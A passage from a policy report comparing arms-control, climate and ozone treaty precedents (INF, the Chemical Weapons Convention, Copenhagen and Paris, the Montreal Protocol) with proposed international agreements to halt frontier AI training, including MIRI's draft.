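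Outsiders had more influence on Moscow. Anderson and Nelson argue that Russia decided to cheat after the 2007 appeal failed, partly because many other countries were acquiring missiles that it could not have. That order of events is doubtful, because Coats said that development had probably begun by the mid-2000s, so Russia may already have been working on the missile when it asked other countries to give up theirs. But Russian officials were complaining about the treaty by 2005, and their worries about neighbours' missiles seem to have been real. They also resented NATO's expansion and American plans for missile defences in Europe.

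None of this explains why Russia cheated when it could have withdrawn legally on six months' notice. Other countries' growing arsenals gave Russia a reason to want out, and later gave the Americans a reason not to work very hard to save the treaty. Those arsenals took about twenty years to become a serious problem, but a capable country that stayed out of an AI halt could become one within months.

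Getting China to join afterwards was no easier. Fu said China had "no interest" in three-way arms reduction talks because its nuclear arsenal was much smaller than the US and Russian arsenals.

### Chemical weapons: a bilateral agreement inside a universal negotiation

The Conference on Disarmament had been working on a universal ban on chemical weapons since 1980, and the United States had given it a complete draft in 1984. At a conference in Paris in January 1989, governments called for a convention "at an early date", according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. When American and Soviet officials began to work together, they were therefore trying to speed up a treaty that other states had been helping to write for years.

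The United States also owned about 28,600 metric tons of chemical weapons and the Soviet Union about 40,000, based on figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization*.

On 23 September 1989 the American and Soviet foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), it set up a data exchange and trial inspections to make the universal convention easier to negotiate, ratify and carry out. The two countries exchanged general data and visited each other's sites in 1990. More detailed data and five inspections by each country followed only in 1994, after the convention had opened for signature.

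President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed a more ambitious agreement in Washington on 1 June 1990. It required both countries to:

- stop producing chemical weapons as soon as the agreement took effect, without waiting for the universal ban
- start destroying their stocks by the end of 1992, and reduce them to 5,000 tons each by 2002
- allow inspectors on site during and after the destruction, and exchange data on their stocks every year
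- encourage every country capable of making chemical weapons to join the universal convention.

The limit of 5,000 tons would have left the Americans with about a sixth of their stock and the Soviets with an eighth.

The agreement never took effect. Its text, published by the American Presidency Project, gave negotiators until the end of 1990 to work out the details of inspection. They missed that date and were still arguing years later, when Russia was short of money to destroy its chemical weapons. The universal convention also made a separate agreement less necessary. In 1996 the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told the American government that the bilateral agreement had outlived its usefulness.

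### What the universal convention took, and what it refused

Governments took about twelve years to write the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Conference on Disarmament finished in September 1992. The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and entered into force more than four years later, on 29 April 1997.

The clearest influence of the bilateral work on the Chemical Weapons Convention is a provision on inspections. Under Articles IV and V, the convention's inspectorate is to avoid duplicating inspections that parties carry out under their own agreements, and it may do less where those are strict enough. The drafters evidently had the Americans and Soviets in mind. But the 1990 agreement never took effect, so the international inspectors had to monitor both countries' destruction programmes themselves.

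Other influences are harder to prove. Both texts require destruction under inspection, yearly data and an end to production, but these ideas were already in the Geneva drafts. In its page on the memorandum, the Federation of American Scientists says only that American inspectors gained experience for the bilateral agreement "and, to some extent," for the convention.

The bilateral work probably helped most by showing that the two countries with the most chemical weapons were willing to destroy most of them. In February 1990, Baker and Shevardnadze also agreed on a plan to speed up the Geneva talks, according to a timeline by the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq's use of poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s also contributed, and the Gulf War of 1991 made other governments more worried about such weapons.

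Washington and Moscow wanted to keep small reserves of chemical weapons until every country capable of making them had joined the convention. For the United States this meant about 2% of its stock. Many governments objected because the convention, much like the NPT, would have let some members keep weapons denied to others, though only for a time. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, and the final text requires every party to destroy all its chemical weapons. Because the bilateral agreement was only a contribution to a wider negotiation, other states could use the parts they liked and reject the reserves.

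The convention also had a sensible rule on entry into force, which required ratification by any 65 states, the same number that India later proposed for the CTBT. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, starting a 180-day countdown, although neither the United States nor Russia had ratified. The US Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Countries that stayed outside would have no seat on its governing council and would face limits on trade in certain chemicals, and American chemical companies lobbied for ratification. This gives some support to Rebecca Johnson's view that a CTBT already in force would have put more pressure on American senators. Russia ratified the convention in November 1997.

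The original deadline for destroying chemical weapons was 2007, but Russia reported finishing in 2017 and the United States finished in July 2023. Israel has signed but not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. Egypt has long linked joining to Israel's nuclear weapons. Syria joined in 2013 but used chemical weapons again afterwards.

### Why other states accepted one ban and not the other

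The INF Treaty had no accession clause, but that was not the main reason it failed to spread. Russia and the United States could have added one, or written a new treaty based on the INF Treaty, if China or India had wanted to join. The omission did lose them time, and it gave other governments no stake in the treaty. The 1990 chemical agreement had no place for other parties either, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote it to support a separate treaty that everyone could join.

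The content of the bargain mattered more. When the two powers asked others to give up chemical weapons, they had the most to destroy themselves, and most other countries had no stocks. Both powers had also largely lost interest in their own chemical weapons, and the US Congress had ordered the destruction of much of the American stockpile in the mid-1980s. When the two powers made their appeal on missiles, they had eliminated their own sixteen years earlier and were asking countries that were still building up to give up weapons they valued.

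The chemical ban was helped a great deal by an ongoing negotiation in Geneva, where American and Soviet ideas could go straight into a draft that dozens of governments already knew. The missile appeal had no such draft. But a similar negotiation would not have persuaded China to scrap most of its missiles, so the lack of one explains the slow progress better than it explains China's refusal.

On this evidence, the United States and China would be more likely to win over other countries if they invited them before halting their own frontier training. If they halted first and invited others years later, they would be asking newer AI powers to stop just as those countries were catching up, with no halt of their own left to offer in return.

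## From Copenhagen to Paris: a great-power climate deal refused, and one that helped

The United States and China, the world's two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, have tried two ways of leading climate negotiations. In December 2009, at a UN conference in Copenhagen, they agreed on a text with India, Brazil and South Africa, and the host asked everyone else to adopt it within hours, but the conference refused. In November 2014, they announced targets for their own emissions and left the treaty to negotiations among all countries, which produced the Paris Agreement 13 months later.

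### The last night in Copenhagen

Nearly every government belonged to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, which set a general aim and few firm duties. Its Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. In 2007 the parties gave themselves two years to agree on what should come next. During 2009 one of their two drafts grew to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets around disputed wording, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

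The two largest emitters were both part of the problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) noted that the American negotiators had no mandate from Congress, which gave other large emitters less reason to commit, and that China refused international monitoring. The Danish hosts made matters worse. A newspaper published a leaked Danish draft in the first week, and on 16 December the Danes announced that they would propose their own texts. Developing countries protested that this bypassed two years of joint drafting. The dispute took up a day before the Danes gave way.

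On 18 December, 25 to 30 governments, many of them represented by presidents or prime ministers, tried to write a short political agreement. They worked on the text all day, but *Copenhagen and the Consequences* explains that the breakthrough came among the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Carnegie's count of only five drafters is consistent with this account.

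The resulting Copenhagen Accord, which was not legally binding, set a goal of keeping global warming below 2°C. Industrialised countries would choose their own emission targets for 2020, and developing countries would list the actions they planned. In a compromise with the Americans, China accepted "international consultations and analysis" of its reports, though nobody had yet defined the phrase. Rich countries promised developing countries close to $30 billion over three years and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020.

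President Obama announced the deal to journalists and flew home. Many delegates first read about it on the internet. At three in the morning the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, presented the text to the full conference and gave delegates an hour to consider it.

### Complaints about procedure and substance

Seven states objected during the night, for reasons that the Bulletin recorded in detail.

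| State | Procedure | Substance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuvalu | Leaders had announced a deal before the conference saw it | No scientific basis, no international insurance scheme, no guarantee that the Kyoto Protocol would continue |
| Bolivia | An hour was too short, and the process was undemocratic | Wanted a 1°C limit and far larger cuts and payments by rich countries |
| Venezuela | Only 25 of 192 countries had taken part, and the parties had given the Danes no mandate | None in the Bulletin's account |
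| Cuba | Supported Bolivia's complaint | Called the offer of money "blackmail" |
| Nicaragua | The text should count only as a submission from its drafters | None in the Bulletin's account |
| Sudan | None in the Bulletin's account of that night | A 2°C limit would be disastrous for Africa, and the money was "a bribe" |
| Costa Rica | Without consensus, the text could only be an information paper | None, and it later supported the Accord |

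Procedure was the more common complaint, but a fairer procedure would not have satisfied everyone. *The Making and Unmaking of the Copenhagen Accord* (Rajamani, 2010) lists Sudan as a member of the small group, so Sudan was objecting to a text from talks it had attended. Grenada had represented the small island states, including Tuvalu, and its delegate called the process "sincere and legitimate". Tuvalu still refused the deal. Like other island states, it had wanted a limit of 1.5°C (Inside Climate News, *Obama’s Copenhagen Pact Unravels*).

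Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela had a better case about procedure. They belonged to ALBA, a left-wing Latin American bloc that had no seat in the small group. Rajamani thinks the Danes left the bloc out because its members might have prevented any deal, accepting the risk that those members would reject the text later. That risk was large because the UNFCCC's parties had never agreed on a voting rule, so they worked under the consensus rule that India had used against the test ban in 1996.

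Most governments wanted to adopt the Accord. The European Union, the African Union and the spokesmen for the poorest countries all supported it, and the Bulletin reports that the great majority thought the small group was representative enough. Britain proposed adopting the text and recording who disagreed, but Rasmussen answered that UN practice did not allow this. At 10:35 that morning, after the UN secretary-general had helped broker a compromise, the conference agreed to "take note" of the Accord. Third World Resurgence explains that in UN usage this means a conference has not approved a document. Governments that supported the Accord could add their names to it.

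Even China and India, which had helped write the Accord, kept their distance from it. A Chinese delegate told the conference that he was unsure what it meant to associate with a text that a "very small group" had negotiated, although China had been at the centre of that group. In January 2010 China and India sent the UN their climate plans without mentioning the Accord, and they added their names to it only in March. Both countries usually negotiated alongside other developing countries, and probably did not want to be seen imposing a text on them. China could face the same difficulty if it wrote an AI halt agreement with the United States.

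### What Cancún adopted a year later

By the next conference, in Cancún in December 2010, more than 140 countries had declared support for the Accord and more than 80 had submitted targets or actions. The promised money may have helped. Rajamani cites a European Commission official who said countries that did not fully support the Accord might not qualify for funds, although Britain said it would not limit its aid in this way.

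The Cancún conference adopted almost everything important in the Accord. C2ES's *COP 16 Cancun* says that the decisions "imported the essential elements", including national pledges, a Green Climate Fund and a system for checking what countries did. They also included the Accord's 2°C goal and its promises of finance. Negotiators added a new framework for adapting to climate change and details that the short Accord had lacked. All but one of the 194 parties supported the result, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010).

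Comparing Copenhagen and Cancún is useful because the procedure changed a great deal while the content changed little. The Mexican hosts opened their meetings to every party and held regular public briefings. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa, repeated daily that "there is no Mexican text". Bolivia tried to stop the Cancún decisions, but Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela did not join it.

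But the procedure was only part of the explanation. Most countries had already endorsed the Accord individually, and many negotiators feared that a second failure would lead governments to abandon the UN talks. Espinosa was also bolder than Rasmussen. When Bolivia objected, she ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto over 193 others, and declared the decisions adopted. This was much easier with only one opponent to overrule.

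The Copenhagen group produced terms that nearly everyone accepted, but its haste delayed their formal adoption by almost a year. Governments could perhaps tolerate such a delay if they wrote a standby halt agreement well before a crisis.

### Targets first, and a text from everyone

On 12 November 2014 Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced their national targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising around 2030, and by then about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources. Officials had prepared the announcement privately for most of that year. The two presidents presented no draft treaty and asked no other government to sign anything, though they hoped others would announce their targets early too.

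The two countries did influence the treaty's wording. Kyoto had divided countries into industrialised ones with binding targets and developing ones without them. The Beijing announcement referred to countries' different responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances", a formula that let a country's duties change as it grew richer. Negotiators from all countries used the phrase in Lima a month later and put it in the Paris Agreement. A further US–Chinese statement in September 2015 narrowed other disagreements, including over reporting. Other governments found this influence easier to accept than the Copenhagen Accord because they could still change the text around it.

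The parties to the UNFCCC adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C, which small island states had sought in Copenhagen. Each party must set a target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but has no legal duty to reach its targets. In the final hours, American lawyers noticed that a sentence on rich countries' targets used "shall" where they had expected "should". The stronger word could have required Obama to seek approval from a hostile Senate, so the secretariat read out a correction.

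At least one government disliked the way the Paris talks ended, too. Nicaragua wanted to object, but the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, brought down his gavel before letting its delegate speak. Nicaragua joined the agreement two years later.

### How much the 2014 announcement explains

The announcement came too late to explain the basic design of the Paris Agreement. The parties had already decided in 2011 to finish by 2015 an agreement that would cover all countries, and in 2013 they asked every government to prepare its own pledge well before the Paris conference. The European Union adopted its target in October 2014, three weeks before the Beijing announcement.

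Voluntary targets are probably the main reason so many governments agreed in Paris. More than 180 countries submitted pledges before or during the conference, and few had reason to reject a treaty that let them choose their own limits. But the Copenhagen Accord had also let countries choose, and the Copenhagen conference did not adopt it. The great powers also did much to establish voluntary targets. The United States was the most prominent supporter of this approach in 2009, and a Harvard Kennedy School case study traces the Paris system back to the Accord.

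French diplomacy mattered more for the conference itself. France consulted governments throughout 2015 and invited national leaders for the opening day instead of the end, so that they could encourage their negotiators without having to draft a text overnight. This helps explain why Paris ended in better order than Copenhagen. But Mexico also ran an open and skilful conference in 2010, and it did not produce a treaty. Mexico's experience supports the argument, made after Copenhagen in the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *The International Climate Change Regime*, that the UN talks had deeper problems than poor chairing.

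The announcement is the only one of these explanations that deals directly with the quarrel between Washington and Beijing. For years American politicians had objected to limits that did not apply to China, while Chinese officials replied that rich countries had caused most of the problem. Once both governments had published targets, neither could easily use the other as an excuse for inaction. Smaller countries could also expect their own efforts to make a difference.

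But the announcement resulted partly from changes within the two countries. China wanted to burn less coal because its cities were badly polluted, and Obama had proposed limits on emissions from power plants in June 2014. Both governments might well have offered similar targets separately. The joint announcement probably made the Paris Agreement easier to reach and somewhat stronger, but it would have achieved much less without the voluntary targets and the years of preparation. An open quarrel between the two governments in 2015 could have ruined the conference.

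Drafters of an AI halt agreement can copy only part of the Paris approach. If each country chose its own limit on training, those most eager to continue training would choose high limits, and the halt would fail. The United States and China would have to agree on a common cap. They could still announce early that they would register their own chips and admit inspectors to their data centres, and then negotiate the treaty with everyone else.

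### Joint ratification in 2016

The Paris Agreement was to take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties, producing at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. On 3 September 2016, Obama and Xi together handed over their countries' documents for joining in Hangzhou, China. By the UN's figures, the two countries produced about 38% of emissions. India joined on 2 October, and the European Union took the total past the threshold three days later. The agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than 11 months after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years.

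If the United States and China had both stayed out and everyone else had joined when they did, the agreement would not have taken effect until late 2019. All the other parties together produced about 62% of emissions by the same figures, but that includes 7.5% from Russia, which did not join until October 2019. Without Russia, the remainder falls just short of the required 55%.

Neither the United States nor China could have blocked the Paris Agreement alone, because each produced around 20% of global emissions. This was a sensible improvement on the test ban's list of 44 required states. A halt agreement could count shares of the world's AI computing power instead, but a threshold high enough to require both the United States and China would give each a veto.

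### The United States leaves twice

Obama's government had a particular reason to hurry, because a presidential election was due on 8 November 2016. Under Article 28, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal until the agreement has bound it for three years, and must then wait another year to leave. Donald Trump won the election and announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but the exit could not take effect until 4 November 2020. The rule did not make the United States cut emissions, though, and Trump's government stopped working towards the American target long before that date.

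President Biden reversed the decision on taking office, and the United States was a party again on 19 February 2021. These rapid changes were possible because Obama had joined the agreement without a Senate vote. Senate approval would have taken much longer, if it had come at all, but it might also have made the commitment harder to abandon.

Trump gave notice a second time on 27 January 2025. The three-year restriction had expired, so this withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, the date given in the United Nations' official notice to the parties, *United States of America* (2025). The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*.

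The United States is now leaving the underlying convention as well. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered the withdrawal, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that no other country has ever announced that it wants to leave. The government gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027 under the terms in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the convention but not to the Paris Agreement.

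A later president could not return as quickly as Biden did, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention would still be enough to rejoin it. The Democrats made gains in the congressional elections of November 2026, and American politicians at that month's UN climate conference in Antalya promised that their country would rejoin. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, also reports that the federal government has stayed away from these conferences two years running.

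The agreement has survived without the United States. China and nearly all the other parties have stayed, although the Antalya conference failed to agree on a proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The American absence may have made this failure more likely, but governments were arguing over fossil fuels long before the United States left.

Other countries can remain in the Paris Agreement partly because cutting emissions often has local benefits, such as cleaner air, and because they can set modest targets. If the United States left an AI halt and resumed training, China would have a strong reason to resume too. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI require four months' notice of withdrawal, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The notice would give the remaining parties time to prepare to restart training, but no reason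 to keep the halt.

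## The Montreal Protocol: a group of producers that drew in the rest

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and electronics cleaning, and halons, used mainly in fire extinguishers. Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community (EEC) signed on the first day. In September 2009 the Protocol and its parent convention became the first UN treaties that every state had ratified, according to the web page *Treaties and Decisions*. The Protocol is the best evidence that a few capable states can set limits for themselves and then persuade everyone else to join.

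### A small group with most of the market

The talks were open to other countries. Representatives of 46 nations adopted the text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. But the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) notes that developing countries took little part in the early negotiations. The main argument was between the United States, which wanted to restrict particular uses of CFCs, and the EEC, which preferred to limit production capacity. The final text controlled both production and consumption, and required industrialised countries to halve both for CFCs by the late 1990s.

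The OECD lists 1986 consumption of these chemicals in 20 large markets, weighted by the damage each chemical does. The first-day signatories accounted for about 77% of the total. Adding the Soviet Union, which signed in December 1987, raises the share to 88%. The signatories' share of production was probably higher, because most developing countries made little or none. China accounted for 4% of consumption and India for 0.2%.

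The signatories could therefore make a good start without China and India, but they could not ignore them for long. The two countries had nearly 40% of the world's people, many of whom would soon be able to afford refrigerators. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites an estimate that China and India would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008.

### Entry into force by share of consumption

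No large producer wanted to cut its output while competitors kept producing. The negotiators addressed this through the rule for entry into force, which UNEP's *Article 16* reproduces. The Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 parties, representing at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it by then. If these conditions were not met by that date, it would take effect 90 days after they were.

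The rule required most of the big consumers to join but didn't name them, so it didn't give each one a veto, as the test ban's 44-state clause later did. By the OECD's figures, the United States accounted for 32% of consumption and the EEC for 30%. Neither could quite block the treaty alone, but either could have done so with Japan or the Soviet Union.

Mexico ratified first, on 31 March 1988, and the United States followed three weeks later, according to the Dutch government's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. Eleven states had ratified by mid-October, but reaching the required share of consumption took longer. In early December the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and the smaller parties together accounted for only about 58%. The EEC and seven of its members ratified on 16 December, which took the total well past two thirds. The treaty entered into force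 on the planned date, less than 16 months after the signing, with 29 states and the EEC as parties.

The same threshold would work less well for an AI halt. Several large consumers shared the market for CFCs, whereas most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A two-thirds rule would give the United States a veto, and the parties might be able to reach two-thirds without China.

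### The ban on trade with outsiders

The parties worried that some countries would stay out and let others protect the ozone layer for them, and that chemical companies would move their factories there. So they agreed to restrict trade with non-parties, in stages:

- From January 1990, parties could not import CFCs or halons from non-parties.
- From January 1993, they could not export these chemicals to non-parties either.
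- By May 1993, nearly all parties had to stop importing certain products that contained them, including refrigerators and car air conditioners.
- The parties would also consider restricting goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics.

The 1987 text would have let exporters in industrialised countries keep selling to non-parties after 1993, but their governments could no longer have subtracted those sales when calculating national consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would have had to count all 100 as its own. Exporters therefore had a reason to urge their customers to join. An amendment agreed in London in June 1990 replaced this rule with a ban on exports to non-parties.

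A non-party could escape the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the Protocol's limits. This exemption weakened the complaint that the parties were punishing countries simply for not joining. A halt agreement could offer Taiwan a similar exemption, so that it could comply without the parties having to agree on whether it is a state.

South Korea is the clearest example of a country that the trade measures influenced. It made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the cost of switching to exceed any aid it would get. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and American and European restrictions could have hurt them badly. South Korea joined on 27 February 1992. The following year the parties decided not to restrict goods made with CFCs, because finding traces of the chemicals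 was too expensive and sometimes impossible. The threat of restrictions had therefore helped to bring in South Korea, although they never took effect against its electronics.

South Korea had other reasons to join, including public concern about the ozone layer and the chance of technical help, so the trade measures do not fully explain its decision. The OECD still considers them important and describes an "accelerator factor", in which each new party leaves a smaller market for countries still outside.

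Suppose a non-party exports goods worth *E* dollars a year, the ban covers all of them, and parties make up a share *s* of the foreign market. The non-party then loses about *s* × *E* a year. If its customers are distributed around the world in the same way as consumption was in 1986, according to the OECD's figures, each $100 million of exports shrinks as follows.

| Date | Large consumers that had joined since the row above | Parties' share of consumption | Exports left to an outsider |
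| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 1989 | United States, EEC, Japan, Soviet Union, Canada, Mexico | 88% | $12 million |
| End of June 1990 | Australia, South Africa, Brazil, Thailand, Venezuela, Malaysia | 93% | $7 million |
| 14 June 1991 | China, Poland, Argentina | 98.5% | $1.5 million |
| 27 February 1992 | South Korea, Philippines | 99.6% | $0.4 million |

These numbers are rough, since they leave out countries missing from the OECD's list and treat every restriction as if it were already in force. They suggest that the first group accounted for most of an outsider's loss. An outsider would have lost $88 million when the treaty took effect, and later accessions could add only $12 million. If the United States had begun alone, the loss would have been $32 million, and the EEC's arrival would have nearly doubled it. The accelerator matters most to a coalition that starts with a modest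 share of the market.

The changes shown in the later rows mattered to countries that hoped to trade with others outside the treaty. Just before joining, China accounted for almost three quarters of the consumption still outside the treaty, so its accession left India without a large trading partner there.

### Ten years' grace

Developing countries objected that industrialised ones had caused the problem and had already enjoyed cheap refrigeration. The Protocol gave them ten extra years to meet each limit, provided they used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person. They could increase their consumption in the meantime. The other parties could accept this because these countries used so little.

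DeSombre thinks the delay was too small an incentive for most developing countries, and names only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela as major CFC users among those that had joined by the time of the London negotiations. The treaty records suggest the original terms were more effective than that. More than two dozen developing countries had joined by the end of June 1990, including Malaysia and Thailand. Brazil joined on 19 March 1990, three months before the London meeting, according to both the Dutch list and the United Nations' *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*, the depositary's own record. DeSombre dates Brazil's accession to 1992 and credits it to the fund created in London.

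The grace period and the trade measures probably worked well together for countries that imported their CFCs. Such a country could join, keep its supply and give up nothing for ten years, whereas it risked losing its supply much sooner if it stayed out. More than 50 states joined in 1992 and 1993, around the time that the bans on exports and products began. Aid had also become available by then, so it is not possible to tell from the timing alone how much of the increase was due to the bans and how much to the aid.

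Another drawback of the delay was that it let consumption grow legally. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled. By 1999 China was making 90% of the world's halons.

### The fund that brought in China and India

China and India could make their own CFCs, so losing foreign supplies did not worry them much. DeSombre adds that producers outside the treaty could have supplied other non-parties and created a rival trading bloc. Both governments said they would join only if they got enough financial help.

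In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create what became the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries would pay the extra costs that developing countries faced in complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to other chemicals. The United States had at first opposed the fund because it feared developing countries would expect the same in every later environmental treaty, and they largely did. The Fund received $160 million for 1991–93, with another $80 million for the accession of China and India.

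China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Money was probably decisive for both, since they had openly asked for it and joined after getting it. The total of $240 million over three years was small compared with the $28 billion of goods and services that depended on CFCs each year in the United States alone.

The two governments also got more influence over the treaty than they would have had in 1987. The parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every party six months after notification, including those that voted against it. Under the original text, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least half of the parties' total consumption, so none could pass if the United States and the EEC both opposed it. The London amendment replaced the second condition with separate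 majorities among developing and industrialised countries, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows. Developing countries also received half the seats on the Fund's 14-member committee.

The large consumers in the ozone treaty gave up a privilege within three years because they needed the newcomers' cooperation. The original parties to the 1963 test ban, by contrast, kept their veto and used it against the other members in 1991. A US–Chinese halt agreement could include a change like the ozone treaty's from the start, for example by giving later parties a collective vote on new limits once enough of them had joined.

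The Fund had a predictable weakness in that a country could expand a harmful industry and expect others to pay for closing it. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Fund's committee eventually stopped paying in such cases, and also refused to help close plants built after August 1995.

### What would work for AI chips

Advanced AI chips have even fewer producers than CFCs did. CFCs were cheap and fairly easy to make, and South Korea could supply half its own needs within a few years. A country that lost access to TSMC's factories and ASML's machines would take much longer to replace them. A ban on chip sales to non-parties would therefore be a serious threat to most states from the first day, and some draft AI agreements already include such a ban.

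China is the important exception because it is building its own chip industry. If China and the United States wrote the agreement together, a state outside it would have no large supplier left. If China stayed out, it could sell chips to other holdouts, much as DeSombre feared that China and India would do with CFCs. A small coalition of the United States and its allies would therefore have much less trade leverage than one that included China.

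Chips also last for years, so a state that bought enough of them before the ban could keep training. It might rent computing power abroad too, so the parties would have to restrict cloud services as well as chip shipments. Smuggling would be another problem. Illegal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s, but the main customers were garages refilling car air conditioners, and large companies mostly avoided it. The most dangerous buyer of smuggled AI chips would be a large government-backed developer, which would not worry about breaking another country's export laws.

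Companies developed substitutes for CFCs because the ozone treaty guaranteed them customers. DeSombre shows that the treaty's success can't be explained, as it sometimes is, by good substitutes already being available. DuPont, the main American producer, had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s and started again only in 1986, during the negotiations. Many of the substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, though some users ended up saving money. Texas Instruments, for example, cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year by redesigning how it made electronics.

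A halt on AI training would not create the same kind of opportunity. Companies could still earn money from existing models, but a government that wanted a more capable system would have to go without one. Better algorithms would also weaken a cap on computing, whereas new inventions made the ozone agreement easier to keep.

The benefits of joining were also easier to see. Every country needed protection from ultraviolet radiation. A 1996 study described by the OECD estimated that skin cancer would have quadrupled by 2100 without controls, but would rise by only about 10% at its peak under the stricter limits agreed in 1992. But much of this evidence came after the treaty. By 1987 scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but nobody had yet observed damage to people or crops. Governments can therefore act before the harm is certain, although giving up a refrigerant is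 much easier than giving up a possible military advantage.

The greatest difference is how much harm a holdout could do. A country with 1% of CFC consumption caused about 1% of the damage each year, so the parties could wait for it. The most dangerous AI system might come from a single training run in a country with very little of the world's computing power. Finke also contrasts the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone with the fast, exponential development of AI. China joined the ozone treaty almost four years after the signing and India almost five, which would be far too late once a halt was active.

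For the same reason, an AI halt could not include a similar grace period. Ten more years of CFC use in poor countries was acceptable in exchange for their membership, but a newcomer that could train without restrictions for that long could overtake the states that had stopped. Parties to a halt could safely give new members extra time only for administrative duties, such as registering older chips. Payments would be easier to copy, although most countries with a realistic chance of building frontier systems would probably ask for much more than China and India did in 1990.

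A standby agreement would at least give its founding states time to recruit others before the halt began. They would have to decide when the trade measures should start. If the measures began only when the halt did, most governments could put off joining until then. If they began at once, chip companies would lose customers for the sake of a halt that might never happen. South Korea's case suggests that fixed dates in the text would help, since it joined the ozone treaty ten months before that treaty's export ban began.

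## Draft AI halt agreements: who signs first, and what happens to states outside

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, have written the most detailed drafts of an AI halt agreement. MIRI published the fullest one in November 2025. The United States and China would conclude it first, and other states would join later. Its ban on large training runs would apply as soon as it entered into force, so it is not a standby agreement. But its fifteen articles cover most of what a standby text would need, including who takes decisions, who inspects data centres, and how the parties treat states that stay out.

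### A council of two

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and appoints the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections. Both members must agree to any new decision, and either can veto what the technical body does. Council members alone fund the regular budget.

The same two governments control amendments. An amendment binds every party as soon as the Council agrees to it, without ratification by any parliament. Other parties can make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. The 1963 test ban gave later members more power, because a majority of all parties also had to approve an amendment. Scher and colleagues argue that AI moves quickly and that a small group can respond faster. They also expect the two countries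 to have an outsized say whatever the text says.

The difference would affect other parties' laboratories. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in roughly a week, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A Brazilian university could therefore need Chinese and American officials on site before it started a fairly modest experiment. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, but not to anyone else.

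The consensus rule is also a problem for the two founders. A party that suspects another of hiding a data centre can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the whole Council has to approve it, so as written, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as their model, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence services to find hidden sites, which is less reassuring for parties without satellites.

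### How a third state would join

The draft has no article on signature, accession or entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can accede to a treaty only if the text allows it or the parties agree. Without an accession clause, France could join only with the consent of both the United States and China. The INF Treaty had the same gap, so drafters should add an accession clause, which would take only a paragraph.

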